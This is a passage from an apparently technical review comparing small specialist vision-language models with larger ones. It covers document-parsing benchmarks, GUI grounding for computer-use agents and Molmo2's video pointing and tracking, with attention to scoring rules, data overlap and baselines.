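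Some of the differences probably come from how the models format their answers, not from how well they read. Qwen3.5-397B scores 65.4 for tables on clean pages and the smaller Qwen3.5-122B scores 83.0, although their text accuracy is almost identical. It is more likely that the larger model often writes tables in a form that the scoring program handles badly, even though the instructions asked for HTML, than that it misreads the words inside them.

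Image size may also matter. For the first 40 models, the developers shrank every page until its longer side measured at most about 1,024 pixels. The median original has 16 million pixels, so an A4-shaped page of that size would lose about 95% of them. This could hurt multi-stage specialists most, because they rely on cropping small print at full resolution. It may also explain part of the drop from scores above 90 on OmniDocBench to the seventies here. The developers conclude that document parsing is "far from solved", but low scores on shrunken pages are weaker evidence for that than low scores on the originals would be.

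### What physical capture costs

In the September results, general-purpose models lost an average of 9.30 points between the clean pages and the physically captured ones, while multi-stage specialists lost 14.23. One-pass specialists lost 13.48 in the May results, so reading the whole page at once does little to prevent the drop. Digital damage lowered scores less than physical capture did. In May, general-purpose models lost 0.99 points to it and multi-stage specialists lost 4.90.

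The developers suggest that training data explains the gap. General-purpose models learn from images of every kind, including bad photographs, while document specialists learn mostly from clean pages. This is plausible, but the two groups also differ in size, and the Qwen3.5 family makes it possible to look at size separately:

| Model | Loss from digital damage | Loss from physical capture |
|---|---|---|
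| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 (0.9 billion) | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| GLM-OCR (0.9 billion) | 5.6 | 10.3 |

The smallest Qwen3.5 loses as many points on physically captured pages as the two specialists of its size, and the larger Qwen3.5 models lose steadily fewer. The general-purpose group's advantage on these pages therefore seems to come in good part from its larger models. On digitally damaged pages, even the smallest Qwen3.5 loses only 1.5 points, so the training-data explanation fits better there. These are only a few models, and one that already reads clean pages badly has fewer points to lose.

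Eighty-three of the captured pages are unreadable, so no model can score full marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 1.9 points higher on the captured pages than on the clean ones. Every captured image derives from a clean one, so reading ability can't easily explain that result. Gaps of a point or two on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence of a difference in reading ability.

### What specialisation bought OvisOCR2

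PureDocBench has scores for both OvisOCR2 and its base model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The two models have the same size and architecture, so the difference between their scores comes from training.

On the captured pages, the untuned base scores 50.2 for text (an edit distance of 0.498), 44.6 for formulas and 49.0 for tables, for a mean of 47.9. It scores 60.8 on clean pages and 59.3 on digitally damaged ones, so its average across the three kinds of page is 56.0. OvisOCR2 averages 75.1, about 19 points higher. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 0.8 billion to 122 billion parameters without special training for documents adds 18 points. On this task, specialised training therefore raised the average slightly more than making the model 150 times larger.

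Not all of the 19 points represent better reading. OvisOCR2 learned to write tables and formulas in one consistent style, while its base model had only a short instruction. OvisOCR2's synthetic training pages also came from generated HTML, as PureDocBench's pages do. Even with no test page in the training data, training on such pages could help more on PureDocBench than on a company's own scans.

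OvisOCR2's makers tested it on this benchmark themselves. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* gives an average of 75.06 and describes it as the highest score. The benchmark's developers obtained 75.10, which is close enough to make the reported score credible. However, TeleOCR and GLM-5.3-Flash now both score higher.

### The case for small specialists

PureDocBench reports that MinerU2.5-Pro matches Kimi K2.6, which has about 800 times as many total parameters and activates 32 billion of them per token, and it doesn't conclude that users should abandon small parsers. TeleOCR is stronger evidence for small parsers, since it beats Claude Opus 5 and comes within 1.2 points of GLM-5.3-Flash. Anyone with many clean pages to transcribe could reasonably choose one of these small models even if a larger one scored slightly higher.

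The results also weaken the simpler argument that small models succeed because they are specialists. Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model, averages only a quarter of a point below MinerU2.5-Pro. Specialisation seems to matter most at around one billion parameters, where the untuned Qwen model does badly. At four billion, a recent general-purpose model matches many specialists, although the best specialists remain well ahead.

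Formulas are hard for models of every size. Among the first 40 models, the highest average formula score over the three versions is 66.7, from Qwen3.5-4B. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scores 66.0. Scores are low partly because the measure gives no credit for a formula whose code fails to render, however small the mistake.

### A photographed OmniDocBench from the makers of PaddleOCR-VL

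Small specialist models clearly win on a second benchmark of photographed pages. For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed all 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench v1.5 and captured each in five ways: on a scanner, on bent or crumpled paper, from a screen, in difficult light and at an angle. The correct answers for the original pages still apply, so the benchmark can show how much each kind of capture lowers a model's score.

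| Model | Parameters | Scan | Bent paper | Screen | Light | Angle | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 0.9 billion | 94.74 | 92.48 | 92.78 | 93.28 | 92.66 | 93.19 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 0.9 billion | 93.43 | 91.25 | 91.76 | 92.16 | 91.66 | 92.05 |
| GLM-OCR | 0.9 billion | 92.67 | 90.68 | 91.75 | 91.12 | 85.39 | 90.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not published | 89.47 | 88.90 | 88.86 | 89.53 | 89.45 | 89.24 |
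| Qwen3-VL-235B | 235 billion | 89.43 | 89.99 | 89.27 | 89.27 | 86.56 | 88.90 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 0.9 billion | 92.11 | 85.97 | 82.54 | 89.61 | 77.47 | 85.54 |

The Baidu team that built this benchmark also makes the PaddleOCR-VL models, which take the top two places. Cui and colleagues' own table only partly supports their conclusion that compact specialists "consistently outperform much larger generalist models under physical stress". The original PaddleOCR-VL loses almost 15 points between scans and angled photographs, while Gemini 3 Pro loses almost nothing. Versions 1.5 and 1.6, at the same size, fix most of that weakness, and Cui and colleagues credit training on images with varied lighting for part of the newest model's stability. These results better support the conclusion that a model with under one billion parameters can learn to handle photographs if its developers train it to.

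PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 beats Gemini 3 Pro by 2.8 points on Real5-OmniDocBench but trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by 11.5 points on PureDocBench's captured pages. The newer Gemini and the different kinds of capture may explain part of this reversal, but the pages also differ. Real5-OmniDocBench changes the condition of the paper and keeps OmniDocBench's text, layouts and answers, so a parser tuned to OmniDocBench keeps its advantage. PureDocBench changes the contents as well, so its result is the better guide to how PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 would do on photographs of unfamiliar documents, though the benchmark's shrinking of images may have lowered the model's score.

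### Errors in OmniDocBench's own answers

The first version of the PureDocBench paper included an audit of OmniDocBench v1.5. PureDocBench's developers ran MinerU2.5-Pro and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 on the 21,353 page regions that count towards the OmniDocBench score. If both models agreed with the official answer, the region passed. People examined the rest with help from a Claude model and confirmed 2,580 errors, or 12.1% of the scored regions. The abstract of the later version doesn't mention the audit.

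Almost three quarters of the errors are substituted characters, such as "Submlsslon" for "Submission". Others are differences in format, such as an official answer of "-0.154" where the page has "-15.4%", which penalises a model for copying the page faithfully. The real number of errors may be higher, because the audit would miss any mistake that both parsers also made. When the developers compared their list with the latest public release of OmniDocBench, 98% of the errors were still there.

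The developers argue that the top models' rankings are unreliable because the error rate is larger than the one or two points between them. But the error rate isn't comparable to a gap in scores, because one wrong letter makes a whole paragraph count as an error even though it hardly changes the edit distance. Rescoring MinerU2.5-Pro with corrected answers lowered its text edit distance from 0.037 to 0.036 and raised its table score from 90.8 to 91.1, which together add about 0.13 points to its overall score. A correction of that size could reorder the top four parsers on v1.6, which are within 0.29 points of each other, but it could not account for the specialists' lead of several points over large models.

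### How far rankings depend on the scoring rules

The scoring rules can move a model much further in the rankings than the annotation errors do. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) repeatedly ranked 16 models on the same OmniDocBench v1.5 output under different rules. Thirteen were document parsers and three were proprietary general-purpose models. The rankings use only text edit distance and leave out tables and formulas.

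OmniDocBench's software has six strategies for matching a transcript to the official answer, which combine three matching methods with two formats of the answer. The simplest method pairs each piece of the transcript with one piece of the answer. A more flexible method, improved in v1.6, can merge or split pieces first. The third treats the whole page as one long string, so no pairing is necessary. The default answer format is the original list of labelled regions. The other is a Markdown version of the same page that merges, omits or rewrites some regions.

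Afolabi and Lee measured how well two rankings agree with Kendall's tau. It considers every pair of models and checks whether both rankings place them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose one strategy ranks four models W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them X, W, Z, Y. Of the six possible pairs, four are in the same order in both rankings and two (W and X, Y and Z) are reversed. Tau is therefore (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones average about 0.

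The two answer formats produced similar rankings when the program compared whole pages, with a tau of 0.77. With region-by-region text matching, tau between the formats averaged only about 0.33, as in the four-model example, and nearly a third of all pairs of models changed order. Using the improved v1.6 method with both formats still gave a tau of only 0.40.

GLM-OCR came second when the program used the flexible method with the labelled regions, but thirteenth when it paired pieces one to one with the Markdown version. The same change moved RolmOCR, an 8-billion-parameter parser, from fourteenth to fifth. Afolabi and Lee suggest this is because GLM-OCR adds a lot of formatting, which the labelled-region score hardly penalises, while RolmOCR divides its text in different places from the annotators. Their manual review also suggests that the labelled-region format is lenient about extra text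 in general. The default leaderboard uses this format, so it may penalise invented sentences too little.

The models' ranking also changes with the type of page. Tau between rankings on different page types averages 0.48, and is only 0.07 between academic papers and research reports. The parser dots.ocr ranks first overall but tenth on academic papers. Replacing edit distance with two other measures of text similarity has less effect, with an average tau of 0.78. The ranking also stays largely the same on scanned copies of the same pages from Real5-OmniDocBench, with a tau of 0.80.

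With only 16 models, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the tau of 0.40 runs from about −0.04 to 0.77. Tau also ignores the size of score gaps, so a swap between two nearly tied models counts as much as a swap between two that are far apart. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust a parser's exact rank, including claims that one small parser is better than another. It is weaker evidence about how small specialists compare with large models, because gaps in the overall score are often wider there and much of the difference comes from tables.

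### Difficult books and search

For *DR.DOCBENCH*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose pages they expected parsers to get wrong. The benchmark has 4,514 pages from 312 books and scanned documents in 52 subjects, and includes sheet music, chemical structures and crowded reference works. People with advanced training in the relevant field annotated the specialised material. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 61.94 overall and Kimi K2.5 60.38, while MinerU2.5 scores 54.37 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 34.78. The overall score includes reading order, which OmniDocBench's does not.

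The specialists still do well on tables. MinerU2.5 has the highest table score of all twelve models, at 55.9, and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 scores 51.8, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 48.9. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 falls behind on plain text, with an edit distance of 0.73, which is surprisingly bad for a model that reads other benchmarks' pages well. It averages only 57 even on its three best subjects, which include history and young adult fiction. A problem with its output format or the online service that Yang and colleagues used seems at least as likely a cause as an inability to read novels.

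The selection of pages also complicates the comparison. Yang and colleagues kept the documents on which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, MinerU and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed most. They write that the parsers used for selection are distinct from those tested, but their results table lists all three. When parsers disagree, at least one is wrong, so the method favours pages that these systems get wrong. This puts them at a disadvantage to GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.5, which weren't used for selection. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.13 despite this disadvantage, so the selection alone probably doesn't explain why the small parsers trail.

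None of these scores measures what happens when somebody uses the transcripts. InduOCRBench, from *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers one common use, in which a program searches transcribed documents for relevant passages and a language model answers from them. As the title indicates, accurate optical character recognition (OCR) does not guarantee good results. Examples from PureDocBench show how this can happen. On a product certificate, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 transcribed the model number "TMCF-600M" as "THE 600M". The mistake barely changes the page's edit distance, but a search for the number would miss the document. On a component's data sheet, Logics-Parsing-v2, a 4-billion-parameter parser, got one letter of a unit wrong and changed an electrical limit from 15 nanohenries to 15 millihenries, which is a million times too large.

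## Finding the right button on a screen

A program that operates a computer for its user has to turn an instruction such as "open the export menu" into a click in the right place. Researchers call this step GUI grounding. GUI stands for graphical user interface, the windows, menus and icons of ordinary software. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction and outputs a position, usually as a pair of coordinates. The answer counts as correct if the point falls inside the box that marks the target. The best small models now beat open models many times their size on this task. How they compare with closed models depends largely on which ones a paper includes.

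### ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-Pro

*SeeClick* (2024) introduced ScreenSpot, a test with 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens. According to Voxel51's *screenspot v2*, about 11% of its items had problems such as misplaced boxes, which another team corrected in a second version. Small models get nearly all of that version right. POINTS-GUI-G-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Tencent's WeChat group, scores 95.7% on it, and UI-Venus-72B, which is nine times the size, scores 95.3%.

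*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is much harder. People with at least five years' experience of a program captured their screens during normal work and marked the targets. The test covers 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, and three operating systems. The annotators turned off display scaling, so every button appears smaller, and some screenshots span two monitors. The average target fills 0.07% of the screenshot, which is equivalent to a square about 76 pixels wide on a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. In ScreenSpot, the average is 2.01%. The best model that Li and colleagues tested without a search method scored 18.9%.

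The test has 1,581 items, so one percentage point is about 16 items. Li and colleagues' counts for each application add up to 1,581, and Voxel51's *Dataset Card for ScreenSpot-Pro* describes a hosted copy of the same size.

Icons without a text label are the hardest targets. *BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that finds 71.2% of the labelled targets in creative software but only 37.0% of the unlabelled icons.

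### Training a model to click

Most developers start with supervised examples, each pairing a screenshot and an instruction with the correct position. For *POINTS-GUI-G*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined more than a dozen public datasets and converted all their coordinates to one scale. They discarded examples whose marked position matched nothing visible, using a separate program that detects buttons and text. To make harder examples, they had a language model write web-page code imitating professional software, and they layered several windows on one desktop.

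Image size mattered as much as the examples did. Zhao and colleagues at first limited training images to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels but tested the model on larger ones. Making the training and test image sizes more similar raised the model's ScreenSpot-Pro score by more than ten points.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with an automatic check, which gives each predicted point (*x*, *y*) a reward:

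$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max} \text{ and } y_{\min} \le y \le y_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The four limits are the edges of the target's box. Training then compares each attempt with the others on the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If two of eight attempts hit the button, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each hit gets an *A* of about +1.7 and each miss about −0.6.

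This reward takes little compute because the program just compares four pairs of numbers, and no person or second model has to judge the answer. It is exact because it is the benchmark's own scoring rule, so training improves the same quantity used to score the test. Document scores depend on matching rules because a correct transcript of a page can take several forms, whereas a point is either inside a box or outside it. The remaining source of error is a box that an annotator or a program has drawn in the wrong place.

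More elaborate rewards add little. Shi and colleagues compared the in-or-out rule with two rewards that give partial credit for near misses. The three versions of their model scored between 62.7% and 63.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, with the in-or-out rule at 63.2%.

Under this rule, the model learns nothing when every attempt misses or every attempt hits, because all the rewards are then equal and every *A* is zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept only tasks on which the model succeeded in some attempts, but no more than 75%. In *GroundGUI*, Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a distillation stage before reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the model was given the screenshot with the correct box highlighted. The model in training was given the plain screenshot and learned to match the copy's probabilities for each digit of the coordinates. They gave the first digits more weight because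 a wrong first digit moves the click much further than a wrong last digit.

Shi and colleagues trained their model both to find the position an instruction describes and to write an instruction for a given position. The model earns a reward for an instruction it writes only if the wording is close to the original and at least one of its four attempts to find the position from that instruction succeeds. With the same reward, adding the instruction-writing task raised the score from 63.7% to 66.6%.

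The two teams' results differ on which training stage helped most. Xie and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.9% to 62.4% with supervised examples and only to 63.9% with the later stages. Shi and colleagues' model gained 0.9 points from supervised examples and 6.4 from reinforcement learning. The starting scores may explain part of the difference. Both teams began with general-purpose Qwen3-VL models. Xie and colleagues took the 49.9% for their 8-billion-parameter version from an earlier publication, while Shi and colleagues measured 59.3% for the 4-billion-parameter version themselves. The larger model is unlikely to be nine points worse, so some of the 12.5-point gain from supervised examples probably comes from a difference in test settings.

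Like the document parsers, GroundGUI learned partly from large closed models. About half of its training examples come from tutorial videos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the instructions for those examples, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 located the targets when a Qwen model's prediction was uncertain.

### Zooming in before answering

A model can also improve its answer without further training by making a second pass over part of the screenshot. In the simplest version, which Li and colleagues call ReGround, the model guesses a position on the full screenshot, a program crops the area around it, and the model answers again from the crop.

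Cropping a screenshot before enlarging it gives the model more image data about a small icon, without requiring a larger language model. For example, if a model shrinks every image to about two million pixels, a screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels loses half its width and height, and an icon 32 pixels wide shrinks to 16. In a model like Qwen2.5-VL, where one image token covers 28 by 28 pixels, the icon then fills about a third of a token. If the program instead crops a region a quarter of the screen's width and height from the original file and enlarges it to two million pixels, the icon becomes 64 pixels wide and covers about five tokens, so the model receives about sixteen times as much image data about it.

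Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MHVF*, describe a fuller procedure that uses a single unmodified model:

1. The model answers nine times from the full screenshot, and a program groups nearby answers into at most four regions.
2. The program crops and enlarges each region, and the model locates the target again.
3. The program draws a red ring at each new position and asks the model whether the marked element fits the instruction. The score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".
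4. The program reopens the region with the best score and repeats the search there with narrower crops. The click with the highest score overall is the final answer.

With these settings, one click can require up to 29 outputs from the model, seven of them single-word checks. The procedure raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 23.6% to 53.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Venus-7B, a specialist, from 50.3% to 66.6%. On the web pages of VisualWebBench, the same two models gained only 2.1 points each. This fits the explanation, since zooming should help most where the targets are tiny. However, GTA1-7B, another specialist, lost 3.0 points on MMBench-GUI, a test that covers phones, computers and the web.

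Some developers train the model to zoom in. In *GUI-Eyes*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for choosing crops that contained the target, and it reached 44.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro with 3,000 training examples. They report 16.1% for the starting model, but *MHVF* reports 25.1% and *BiGrounder* 25.9%, which would reduce the gain from about 29 points to 19 or 20. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that narrows its focus repeatedly and scores 52.8% after training on 18,500 examples.

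### How the verdict depends on the baseline

The table lists ScreenSpot-Pro scores in date order, using the model's date for GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed1.8, and the date of the paper reporting the result for the other systems. The scores for those three models come from the comparison tables in *POINTS-GUI-G* and *BiGrounder*, which don't describe how the scores were obtained.

| System | Parameters | Score | Configuration | Date |
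|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not published | 0.8% | Not stated | 2024 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 7 billion | 18.9% | One answer | 2025 |
| OS-Atlas-7B, with GPT-4o guiding the search | 7 billion, plus GPT-4o | 48.1% | Repeated cropping | 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not published | 72.7% | Not stated | 2025 |
| Seed1.8 | Not published | 73.1% | Not stated | 2025 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 8 billion | 59.9% | One answer | February 2026 |
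| GroundGUI-8B | 8 billion | 63.9% | One answer | October 2026 |
| UI-Venus-7B with MHVF | 7 billion | 66.6% | Up to 29 outputs | October 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 65.2% | No additional GUI training | November 2026 |
| BiGrounder-4B | 4 billion | 66.6% | One answer | November 2026 |

Shi and colleagues' detailed ScreenSpot-Pro table, published in November 2026, includes two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. Their own 4-billion-parameter model scores almost 66 points higher than GPT-4o but 6.1 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro.

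GPT-4o's score of 0.8% is a poor measure even of its own ability to find buttons. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to direct a search. It read the instruction, proposed the parts of the screen most likely to hold the target, and checked the result, while the small OS-Atlas-7B supplied the exact positions. Together they scored 48.1%, two and a half times what OS-Atlas-7B scored alone, so GPT-4o was evidently fairly good at identifying roughly where buttons are. Its low score mostly reflects an inability to write precise coordinates, which later models have largely overcome.

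Gemini 3 Pro is a much better baseline, but by November 2026 it was a year old and newer closed models were in use, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, which had labelled data for GroundGUI. Yet Xie and colleagues list no closed models in their ScreenSpot-Pro table. The only closed models listed in *GUI-Eyes*, from January 2026, are GPT-4o and an early version of Claude's computer-use feature, which scored 17.1%. *POINTS-GUI-G*, published a month later, includes Gemini 3 Pro and Seed1.8.

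Old rows remain in these tables partly because authors copy them. Zhao and colleagues took all their comparison figures from an earlier paper, and Shi and colleagues took most of theirs from the original publications. Testing a new closed model would cost money and require decisions about image size and cropping. Publication delays are also part of the reason. The tables show that the best closed models of 2025 were about six points ahead of the small specialists of late 2026. They don't compare the specialists with the closed models of 2026, so they can't support a claim of parity with those.

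Comparisons with open models have a similar problem. BiGrounder-4B beats UI-Venus-72B, which scored 61.9%, and Shi and colleagues describe their model as first among open-source models on this test. But their summary table includes another 4-billion-parameter model, GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, which their detailed table omits. It scored 66.8%, about three test items away from BiGrounder-4B's score.

The newest general-purpose model of similar size may be the most informative baseline. Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, as released, scored 65.2%, ahead of GroundGUI-8B. A shortened version of their own training raised its score only to 65.7%. Specialised training improved older models much more, so much of the specialised models' advantage may disappear as general-purpose developers include more screenshots in their training data. Larger models within a family still score higher. In Zhao and colleagues'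 table, the 2-, 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL score 41.9%, 49.9% and 54.9%. MolmoPoint-8B, which points with special tokens instead of written coordinates, scores 60.2%.

### Shared screenshots and missing buttons

Some results on these tests come from models trained on the test images. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) trains a model on each benchmark's screenshots and instructions, without the answers. This is a legitimate way to study adaptation, but the scores aren't comparable with those of models that weren't trained on the screenshots.

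UI-Vision, a test of desktop software, has a less visible overlap with training data. Xie and colleagues warn that GroundCUA, a popular training set, contains many UI-Vision images. They removed screenshots identical to those in UI-Vision from the GroundCUA examples they used, and their model scored 38.3%. BiGrounder-4B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B, which were also trained on data from GroundCUA, scored 46.6% and 49.9%. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary supervised training raised the UI-Vision score from 26.9% to 39.7%, while the scores on four other tests rose by at most 0.1 points or fell. Shared screenshots could explain the larger gain on UI-Vision, but so could training on the same kinds of software, even without any shared images.

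The usual tests also show little about what a model does when the requested button isn't there. OSWorld-G, a test of desktop screens, includes instructions that the model should refuse. On a revised version of the test, BiGrounder-4B refused none of them, so it would click on something every time. GUI-Owl-1.5-4B correctly refused 29.6%. GroundGUI-8B, whose training included refusals, correctly refused 22.2% on the original version.

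### From one click to a finished task

Booking a ticket or changing a setting takes many actions, and errors accumulate. If each click succeeded 94% of the time, independently and with no chance to correct a mistake, a ten-click task would succeed about 54% of the time. At 67% per click, it would succeed about 2% of the time. Real systems can detect and undo some errors, but they also have to choose what to click, which grounding tests don't measure.

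One common design gives that decision to a large model, the planner, which describes each step in words. A small grounding model then finds the position. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, tested one 7-billion-parameter grounding model, UGround, under five planners on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks:

| Planner | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% |
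| GPT-5-mini | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.7% |

The grounding model was the same throughout, so the planner accounts for the range of scores from 20.9% to 48.7%. The only small open planner scored lowest.

Shi and colleagues instead kept GPT-4o as the planner and changed the grounding model. BiGrounder-4B completed 72.4% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 68.9% for Qwen3-VL-4B, the model it was built from. On OSWorld, which uses desktop software, the figures were 42.8% and 40.2%. BiGrounder-4B's lead was therefore about three points on whole tasks, compared with 7.3 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. The absolute scores depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o with UGround gets 32.8% on AndroidWorld in Shi and colleagues' table and 42.6% in Yang and colleagues'.

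A grounding model in this arrangement must also find the target from whatever wording the planner produces. Shi and colleagues wrote three paraphrases for each of 564 instructions. BiGrounder-4B found 69.5% of the targets from the original wording, but only 60.5% from all four wordings.

Small models can also plan for themselves, but the click reward suits planning less well. A settings page may be reachable through either an icon or a menu, but the training data record only the route that one person took, so the automatic check marks the other as wrong. To reduce this problem, Yang and colleagues lowered the penalty for actions that differ from the recorded one and kept the model close to its starting version during reinforcement learning. Together with supervised training on 81,000 steps with written reasoning, this raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on AndroidWorld from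 30.4% to 42.6%. GPT-4o with UGround scored the same, and GPT-5 with UGround scored 6.1 points higher. On live websites, where two language models judged the outcomes, the small model completed 28.0% of tasks and GPT-5 with UGround completed 29.7%.

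## Pointing, counting and tracking in video with Molmo2

A model can locate a button in a still image with a single point. In a video, it must also find the right moment and recognise an object that reappears in later frames. Molmo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, does this with 4 or 8 billion parameters. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the institute released it on 16 December 2025, together with a 7-billion-parameter version that uses its own language model, Olmo. All three versions are fully open.

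Clark and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo2 beats Google's Gemini 3 Pro at pointing in video (38.4 to 20.0) and at tracking (56.2 to 41.1). It also beats Qwen3-VL-8B at counting (35.5 to 29.6). Molmo2's developers built the tests behind all three results and chose the format in which Gemini had to answer.

### Answers as points in time and space

Molmo2 normally samples two frames per second and turns each frame into 81 image tokens, with the time written beside them as text. It also answers in plain text, giving each point a time, an object number and two coordinates from 0 to 1,000. For example, "0.5 1 606 490 2 511 124" means that half a second into the video, object 1 is at (606, 490) and object 2 is at (511, 124). To track an object, the model repeats the object's number at later times.

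The model also uses this numbering to count. When asked how many penguins appear, it marks and numbers each one, and the last number is the answer. Clark and colleagues compared this with stating the total directly, using 4-billion-parameter models trained for the purpose. Pointing raised accuracy on their own counting test from 28.1% to 34.5%. On BURST-VideoCount, which they derived from another group's object tracks, it made almost no difference (61.5% against 61.3%). Pointing also lets a user see which objects the model counted.

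### Nine datasets without closed vision models

As with the first Molmo, Clark and colleagues collected the data without closed VLMs, because a recipe that requires an existing VLM cannot show how to build one independently. They made nine datasets:

| Content | Size | How the team made it |
|---|---|---|
| Video captions | 104,000 videos | People described clips aloud |
| Questions about videos | 140,000 | People wrote questions and corrected a language model's answers |
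| Points in videos | 650,000 queries | People chose frames and clicked on the targets |
| Object tracks | 29,704 queries | People wrote descriptions for existing tracks |
| Questions about sets of images | 72,000 | People wrote questions and corrected a language model's answers |
| Questions from video captions | 1 million | A language model wrote them |
| Questions from captions and speech | 300,000 | A language model wrote them |
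| Points across several images | 470,000 | Software regrouped older human annotations |
| Questions about charts and documents | 188,000 | Software generated them |

Annotators spoke their descriptions, which is faster than typing, so the captions are unusually detailed. They average 924 words per video, compared with 547 in LLaVA-Video-178K, an earlier dataset. A speech recogniser transcribed the descriptions, a language model tidied them, and the first Molmo added details from single frames.

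The team first considered creating the tracks by extending single points through a video with automatic trackers, but the results were incomplete or unstable. They instead used tracks that people had already annotated in other datasets and asked annotators to write queries that picked out some of the objects. Other annotators checked the queries, and about 70% passed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, drafted the answers to the questions about videos. Claude can process images, but here it received only a written caption. The team's claim that they used no closed VLM to look at the videos therefore holds, but their broader statement that they built all the data "without distilling from proprietary models" goes too far. They list the use of closed text models as a limitation and expect open ones to replace them. The training data for the vision encoder, SigLIP 2, isn't public, so even the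 Olmo version of Molmo2 is not open in every component.

### Training, and which parts mattered

Training had three stages. The first used only still images and text, with 60% of the examples for captioning, 30% for pointing and 10% for language. The second mixed images, videos and text, with video pointing and video tracking each making up 13.6% of the examples. A short third stage raised the frame limit from 128 to 384. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 12,200 GPU hours in total.

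A video caption can have more than 4,000 tokens, while a multiple-choice answer has one, so captions would dominate training if every token counted equally. The team therefore gave each caption token a weight of 0.1 and each pointing token a weight of 0.2. For most other answers, each token's weight was 4/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, so a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as a one-token answer instead of a hundred times. Removing the weighting lowered the average score on video questions from 64.8 to 64.0 and slightly raised the captioning score.

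The third stage raised the average on long videos from 64.4 to 67.4 in the 4-billion model but lowered its captioning score from 42.3 to 39.9. Most of the other changes to the method moved scores by a point or two. The choice of pointing data mattered far more, as this comparison of 4-billion models shows:

| Video pointing data | BURST-VideoCount | Developers' counting test | Developers' pointing test |
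|---|---|---|---|
| Existing academic datasets | 61.6 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| New dataset | 60.0 | 34.3 | 35.0 |
| Both | 61.5 | 34.5 | 31.8 |

The academic data includes examples from BURST, and the new dataset came from the same annotation process as the developers' two tests. A model does well when its training data resembles the test, and one trained only on the academic datasets does poorly on the developers' tests. The new data helped tracking much less, raising the average over five benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.9.

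### What the scores measure

The pointing test has 181 items. A point is correct if it lands on the target object within a three-second window around the annotated moment. *Precision* is the share of the model's points that are correct, *recall* is the share of targets it finds, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

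If a video shows four penguins and the model gives five points, three of them on different penguins, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

The main tracking score, J&F, compares areas, but Molmo2 produces points, so a separate segmentation model, SAM 2, expands each point into a mask, the set of pixels the object covers. J is the overlap between the predicted mask and the true one, divided by the area the two cover together. A predicted mask of 1,000 pixels that shares 600 with a true mask of 800 has a J of 600/1,200, or 0.5. F measures how well the outlines agree, and J&F is the average of the two. The score therefore depends partly on how well SAM 2 draws the masks.

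J&F can also be misleadingly high in crowded scenes. The first Molmo, combined with SAM 2, scores 54.2 on the developers' tracking test, only two points below Molmo2-8B, but its F1 for points is 14.0, compared with Molmo2-8B's 57.1. Clark and colleagues explain that models often produce one large mask over a whole group of people, which overlaps well with the targets without separating them.

The table gives the main results. For the exact counting score, an answer is correct only if it gives the exact number. Elo is a rating calculated from people's choices between pairs of answers.

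| Test | Molmo2-8B | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
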